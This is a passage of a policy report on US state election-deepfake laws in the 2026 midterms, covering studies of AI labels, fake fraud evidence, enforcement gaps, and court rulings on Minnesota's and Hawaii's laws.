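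So Utah's wording is probably too weak a warning for a fake confession, while New York's would be unfair to an ad with a harmless synthetic background.

Several experiments found that labels reduce trust without changing what people think about the issue. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments were about equally persuasive in all three cases, even though 92 percent of participants believed the label they saw, as PsyPost reported. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that in Britain, AI labels made texts seem less accurate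 but had little other effect.

These results don't transfer easily to deepfakes. The strength of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a recorded confession is worthless as evidence if the recording is fake. A label should therefore matter more on a deepfake than on a policy essay, and the experiments with fake confessions suggest that it does.

A candidate's ad also depends on trust in the candidate, which labels can reduce. The political consultants' AAPC Foundation made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate using the same script, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Viewers saw the ads with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", which the foundation considered the most generic wording that any state required.

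In a study covered by Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, viewers' approval fell sharply as soon as an AI label appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Viewers also paid closer attention to the ad. Labels in larger type reduced trust more, while many people didn't notice the smaller ones. Viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust.

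The foundation had an interest in this result because consultants would rather not put labels on their ads, but an independent experiment had a similar result. Brennen's team tested label texts from Michigan's and Florida's laws on ads for fictional candidates. Viewers thought worse of the candidate whose ad carried the label, Engadget reported in *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, though many did not remember seeing the label. The effect was largest among people from the candidate's own party.

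This suggests that even if a label doesn't protect the person in a deepfake, it may make the campaign that used the deepfake look bad enough to regret it. But a broad law like Utah's does the same harm to the reputation of a campaign that only used a synthetic narrator. A law that requires labels only on deceptive fakes would avoid most of that harm.

A minimum label size, like the 4 percent in AB 502, is harder to set because smaller labels are easier to defend in court but viewers are more likely to miss them. The label on the Ossoff clip, for example, was easy to miss on phones.

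### Fakes without a label

Labeling some fakes may lead people to assume that anything without a label is genuine. Psychologists call this the "implied truth effect." Unlabeled fakes from a dishonest campaign or a foreign government would then be more convincing because other people label theirs. This is a particular worry in Utah, where the labeling law doesn't apply to an unpaid fake from an anonymous account.

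Spearing and colleagues cite evidence for this effect, but also several studies in which warnings about AI made people more suspicious of both true and false information. In their own experiment, people who had seen the warning also had less trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness. Each person watched only one deepfake, so the experiment couldn't show how they would treat the next video in their feed. Researchers haven't settled which effect is stronger.

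Labels also get lost when people copy content. Before the 2026 midterms, a false story claimed that dozens of Pennsylvania election workers had admitted destroying Trump ballots on orders from above. The fact-checking site Lead Stories traced it to a Facebook page categorized as "comedian", but the story had spread to other platforms without that clue, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026).

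Viewers can't rely on chatbots to identify deepfakes either. The Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group that works on voting rights, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the fakes themselves.

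### Fake evidence of fraud in Los Angeles

Most state laws on election deepfakes focus on candidates, but Powers Gardner and Cleland say election officials now worry more about fake evidence of a rigged election. Their main example is from California's June 2026 primary, when the Los Angeles County registrar reported that people had used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud.

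The county streams its count live so that anyone can check it, LAist reported. The stream also gives forgers plenty of realistic material. It is unclear who altered the footage, what they changed or how many people saw it, so the case shows that the threat is real but not how much harm it did.

A second, cruder fake from the same primary showed a blue-haired person holding a stack of papers at a ballot box. Social media users shared it on June 5 as proof of fraud in California, even though it had the logo of Google's Gemini, a kind of AI label, in the corner. The box also had misspelled words on it. Tuquero (2026), in *Image of a blue-haired person does not show ‘California voter’ committing fraud*, uploaded the image to Gemini, which detected Google's invisible watermark, confirming that the image was AI-generated.

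The most widespread fraud theory, that Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the mayoral count, didn't rely on AI. Pratt gained votes in every official update, but news websites had briefly shown figures that were out of sync, according to PolitiFact (2026). Major conservative influencers and people close to President Trump took up the theory, according to Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026). On Election Day in November, a ballot scanner malfunction in Westchester County, New York, also led to baseless claims that Democrats were suppressing Republican votes, as Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) reported.

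People who already suspect fraud apparently accept quite weak evidence, so AI fakes may not make a big difference, though these people might also readily believe convincing ones. An experiment on a different kind of fake suggests the effect could be modest. In *False failures, real distrust*, Americans who saw a deepfake about an infrastructure failure reported an average distrust of government of 3.48, against 3.19 in a control group. The same test in Singapore found no effect.

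A ban that protects only candidates would miss the altered footage and the ballot-box image. Time limits can also leave a gap, because the Texas ban and Balderree's proposal for Utah both cover the weeks before an election, and fakes about the count are likely to spread afterwards. AB 502, which was not yet law in June, covers many such fakes for 38 days after a vote, but it can't make a platform remove them.

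A law against fakes that show a candidate doing or saying something may also fail to cover a fake news report in which an invented newsreader describes it. In the fall of 2026, Lead Stories found a fake Cleveland television report, with an AI-generated voice, claiming that four former staffers had accused the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown of sexual assault. The research company NewsGuard linked the clip to a Russian influence operation, and a state court has little power over people in Russia.

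Los Angeles County relied mostly on replying to false claims. Five people in its registrar's office monitor online conversations and respond when they think it could help. In June, the office answered a post on X that claimed officials had rejected tens of thousands of Pratt supporters' ballots over signatures. The office replied that about 9,700 ballots had signatures that didn't match and nearly 3,000 had no signature, and that it had told all of those voters how to get their ballots counted (Tat, 2026, *County elections officials deploy a tool in the midterms to dispel misinformation*). Mendez preferred this kind of counterspeech to a ban. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who saw the false claim also saw the reply.

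### Real footage dismissed as fake

Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Axios that he worries more about politicians dismissing real recordings as deepfakes than about AI-made media duping people. Researchers call the benefit politicians get from these false denials the "liar's dividend". Politicians can benefit even if nobody makes a deepfake, as long as voters know that convincing ones exist. In January 2021, for example, Trump conceded the 2020 election in a genuine video, and some of his supporters suggested the video was fake.

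Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments show that dismissing a real video as a deepfake can work, though not always. When they falsely flagged the real bribe confession as a deepfake, the share of viewers who relied on it to judge Carter guilty fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. For the real meat-eating confession, the share fell by only about four percentage points, and the false flag had no statistically significant effect on how guilty viewers thought she was. The flag also seemed to come from a social media platform, and voters might be more skeptical of a politician with an obvious reason to lie.

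Deepfake laws punish people who distribute fakes, but not politicians who falsely call a real video fake. The laws could make such false claims more of a problem if platforms or officials mistakenly put warnings on genuine footage. A digital record of a video's origin, like the one Utah requires for AI-generated online ads, might help if cameras attached it to real footage, but a candidate filmed on a phone without this feature could still claim the video was fake.

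## Have the laws been enforced, and have they held up outside California?

State deepfake laws led to only a few known complaints in the 2026 campaign, and it is unclear whether any state fined or convicted anyone or got an ad taken down. Outside California, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. Minnesota's ban has so far survived two lawsuits, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional.

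### Michigan's law and its one complaint

Michigan requires a notice on political ads made with AI, even ads that couldn't fool anyone. Several such ads appeared in the state's Republican primary for governor, including an online ad in which Perry Johnson dodges punches from his rival John James. Aric Nesbitt's ad, in which he drives a tractor at Gov. Gretchen Whitmer, ended with the required notice, so the law affected the content of at least one ad.

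Hermani reported that AI-generated ads had led to just one campaign finance complaint in Michigan by mid-July. It is unclear which ad the complaint concerned or what officials did about it.

Campaigns may have been following the law, or their rivals may have thought a missing notice wasn't worth a complaint. A candidate who complains about a cartoonish punch gives the ad more publicity and may look humorless. Some AI content also has no victim. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate, went viral with an AI image that made him look more muscular, according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026). Opponents could gain more from mocking the image than from a ruling on whether it needed a notice. Rogers could also have argued that federal law decides what a Senate campaign must disclose.

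### Complaints and missing labels elsewhere

Oregon's labeling law took effect before the 2024 election, but its first test came in 2026, according to OPB (2026). In July, state election officials were considering whether a man named Lockwood should have included an AI disclaimer. The outcomes of that case and of the complaint about Bruce Blakeman's ad in New York are unclear. State election offices may also have settled other cases that the press didn't cover.

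By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, and about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). The share was still above 70 percent in the project's next count, which Rogelberg (2026) covered in October in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

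The true share could be higher. The Wesleyan Media Project followed news stories about AI ads, watched for AI visuals and searched for ads with AI disclaimers (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The disclaimer search finds only labeled ads, and all three methods could miss an unlabeled ad with subtle AI footage.

But many of the unlabeled ads were probably legal, because 19 states had no deepfake law and some of the other states' laws don't cover federal races, obvious fantasies or ads released long before an election. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of laws for the missing disclosures. Goldin (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, also found that state laws hadn't solved the problem.

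Most of the campaign's best-known deepfakes didn't test the bans either. Georgia had no law when Mike Collins's campaign released its fake of Sen. Jon Ossoff, and Oklahoma had none when a group put a fake hug with Hillary Clinton on television. In Texas, James Talarico's opponents released AI versions of him in June, August and early September, before the state's 30-day ban began to apply on October 4. It is unclear whether any of these ads kept running after that date.

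### Obstacles to enforcement

A candidate who wants to sue over a deepfake has to find out who made it. Nobody publicly identified the person behind the fake video of Utah's governor in 2024. A plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order the platform to hand over account records, but this can take weeks, and the records may lead only to a throwaway email address.

Courts also move more slowly than campaigns. Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody, sued over Minnesota's ban on September 27, 2024. The judge did not rule on his request for an injunction until January 10, 2025, two months after the election. Kohls was trying to block a law, but a candidate trying to block a video could also run out of time. Judges are especially reluctant to order someone to stop speaking before they have decided that the speech is illegal.

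Many political videos come from outside the state holding the election. The Babylon Bee's website has more than 20 million monthly viewers but only about 10,000 active monthly users in Hawaii. Hawaii's law still arguably covered the site's jokes about the state's politicians. A state can take an American publisher to court, at some expense, but it usually can't enforce its law against a foreign one.

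The laws are also hard to enforce against ordinary users who repost a fake. Some apply only to campaign committees, and those that apply to everyone cover far more people than prosecutors could charge. To punish people under a ban for sharing something like the Harris parody, the state would have to show what each of them knew.

Finally, a campaign can follow a labeling law and keep running fake content. A 2023 Republican National Committee ad depicted the country after Joe Biden's reelection and carried the words "Built entirely with AI imagery". Most of the state laws passed since then would let a campaign run a fabricated confession indefinitely with a similar notice. The Kansas Press Association's article describes experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warning labels made people less likely to believe the claims in posts with misleading AI images. But labels that only identified the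 content as AI-generated did little to change how willing people were to share or otherwise engage with it.

### What platforms and AI companies did

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But rules for ads don't cover ordinary posts, such as the video of Spencer Pratt as Batman that Charles Curran posted without buying any advertising.

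The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Meta and X also label some AI-generated content, but that both have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. It is unclear how consistently any of the platforms enforced their rules in 2026. Pratt's AI videos, for example, spread on X without AI labels.

The companies that make AI tools can refuse to create fakes. The Brennan Center's researchers tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, by asking for deceptive pictures such as a dumpster full of ballots (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). After further tests in October, Ahmed concluded that the safeguards still had "significant flaws".

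In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. Some leading AI companies also opened election "war rooms", as social media companies had done in earlier elections (Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*). But a company can police only its own service, and a campaign could make a deepfake by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

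### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's legislature passed its ban in May 2023. The ban covers fakes realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe they show something a person really said or did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the original text, which makes it a crime to distribute such a fake within 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent. The distributor must know, or have good reason to know, that it is a deepfake, and must intend to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A label is not a defense in itself, but a prominent one could persuade a judge that no reasonable person would be fooled.

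Kohls sued together with Mary Franson, a state representative who had reposted the Harris parody. The trial judge held that only Franson had standing, meaning she faced a real enough risk of harm from the law to challenge it in court. Kohls had labeled the video as a parody, which may have weakened his claim to standing because the ban covers only believable fakes.

The judge then refused to block the law for Franson because she had waited too long, suing 16 months after the legislature passed it. A preliminary injunction is meant for people who need urgent help. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld that decision. Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote that the trial judge had not abused her discretion. The appeals court didn't decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

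On March 9, Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear *Kohls v. Ellison*, arguing that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on two important points (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026)). It is unclear what the court did with the petition, but in August Axios still listed Minnesota's ban as in effect.

X sued separately in 2025, arguing that the ban violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicts with Section 230. That July, the court paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let X pursue its Section 230 argument (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025).

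By early December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino had denied X's request for an early ruling because X hadn't shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Users who post deepfakes may face charges, but X gave no example of being injured itself, and the judge thought X was unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly (FindLaw). The case appears to be unresolved.

A few months earlier, X had beaten California's AB 2655 with a similar argument about Section 230. The outcomes probably differed because AB 2655 ordered large platforms to remove and label posts, so it clearly affected X. Minnesota's law bans people from spreading deepfakes but doesn't set up a removal system. Legislators who want a law to survive may notice that a ban on individual speakers is harder for a rich platform to challenge, even though it may restrict speech more.

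### Hawaii's labeling law

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, made it a crime to distribute materially deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk that it would hurt a candidate or change how people voted. The law covered digitally made messages for or against a candidate or ballot measure if they falsely but believably showed someone saying or doing something. Like most state laws on such media, it was a disclosure law, but its penalties were more typical of a ban.

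The regulated period was one of the longest in the country, running from early February of each election year until the general election in November. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and a deepfake meant to cause violence was a felony. The person depicted or any organization that represented voters likely to be deceived could sue.

To be legal, a video had to display a label throughout saying that it had been manipulated and showed things that didn't happen. The label's text had to be at least as large as any other text in the video. If the creator had started with existing footage or photos, the label also had to direct viewers to the originals. The law had no exemption for satire.

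The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers, sued in June 2025. O'Brien wanted to post unlabeled AI images of Gov. Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for them on January 30, 2026, three days before the law was due to apply again (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

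Hawaii argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing because reasonable people wouldn't believe satire. Park replied that people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news and that the images of Green would look very much like him. State officials had also never promised not to enforce the law against the plaintiffs. Franson's lawsuit in Minnesota failed partly because she had waited, while Park let O'Brien sue before posting anything.

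Park then applied strict scrutiny, largely following the reasoning Judge Mendez had used against California's AB 2839. The law restricted speech because of its subject and exempted broadcasters and some online services. It also went beyond defamation and fraud, because speech that only risked causing harm could violate it.

Unlike Mendez, Park didn't think the law's text discriminated by viewpoint, because Act 191 covered flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. But she expected it to discriminate in practice, since "nobody will sue" over a fake that helps them. California's new law, AB 502, also covers both kinds, but California has a better answer to Park's objection because AB 502 lets a rival campaign sue over a flattering fake of its opponent.

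Park agreed that Hawaii has a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but she found that it hadn't tried less restrictive options. The state could reply to fakes, enforce its existing laws on defamation and on false information about when and how to vote, or teach people to recognize fakes. Hawaii's expert agreed that education would help and objected mainly to the cost, but the Supreme Court has held that a state can't restrict speech just to save resources.

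The court record supports the conclusion about education better than the experiments on deepfakes do, because media literacy warnings had little effect in those experiments. Longer courses might work better than a short warning, but Hawaii had to prove that they wouldn't, and its expert's testimony made that difficult.

Park permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the ruling an important victory for satire and the law "overly broad". It is unclear whether Hawaii appealed. In August, Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) still described the law as struck down. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit. Its decisions also bind federal trial courts in Oregon and Washington, two states that require labels.

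### Do courts go easier on labels than on bans?

So far, courts have not been much more lenient toward label requirements than toward bans. Park treated Hawaii's label as compelled speech. She relied on a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that strict scrutiny applies even to a pure transparency rule if it forces people to add statements to noncommercial speech. She also quoted Mendez on how a mandatory label spoils parody. Minnesota's outright ban, the only one challenged outside California, has not been struck down.

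This comparison is misleading because the Minnesota courts never weighed the ban against the First Amendment, and the labels required in California and Hawaii were unusually burdensome. In both states, satirists had to use the labels too, and the labels could fill much of the screen. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a modest label that only campaigns and political committees have to use, though Mendez's opinion left some room for one.

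Michigan's law falls in between. Its notice uses nearly the same words as Hawaii's did, but the notice in Nesbitt's ad took only a few seconds at the end. A satirist could still challenge the law, and a judge who agreed with Park would probably ask why Michigan couldn't rely on fact-checking instead. Michigan is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its judges would be free to disagree with her.

### Assessments after the midterms

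Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The earlier figure of $137 million covered spending only to mid-October.

The ads don't seem to have won many races. Javaid (2026) concluded for NPR that they hadn't swayed voters, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won the Senate race in Texas. Amos (2026) noted in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* that Steve Hilton, who appeared as a gladiator in one of his AI ads, lost the race for governor of California.

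These results are weak evidence about the ads' effect. Republicans, who used AI the most, did badly across the country and would probably have lost many of these races anyway. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, or the ads might have backfired and helped him. The results do suggest that AI ads weren't enough to overcome a bad year for Republicans.

A fake can also take up a candidate's time and money without changing the election result. In June an academic named Martin told PolitiFact (2026) that candidates would have to spend more time responding to false stories when they should be getting their own message out. In August, for example, Talarico responded to the remake of the "daisy girl" ad with his own ad.

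Days before the vote, Lia Merivaki, a professor of government, presented survey data at a Georgetown University meeting showing that election officials worry mainly about inaccurate AI content and losing the public's trust. Election results wouldn't show whether either harm had occurred.

It is even harder to tell whether the state laws made a difference. Before the election, Jackson (2026) reported in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* that regulation in Michigan and elsewhere might not change what people see. The large share of unlabeled ads also suggests that the laws may have had little effect, but the figure is national and combines states with and without laws. Comparing how often similar ads carried labels in the two groups of states would be a better test, though it wouldn't count the deepfakes that campaigns decided not to make because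 of a ban.

In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists said campaigns are still learning how to use AI and have a lot left to try. Javaid also reports that AI companies collected data during the campaign that will help them target future ads at very specific audiences. Ads shown to only a few people would be harder for opponents, journalists and regulators to notice.
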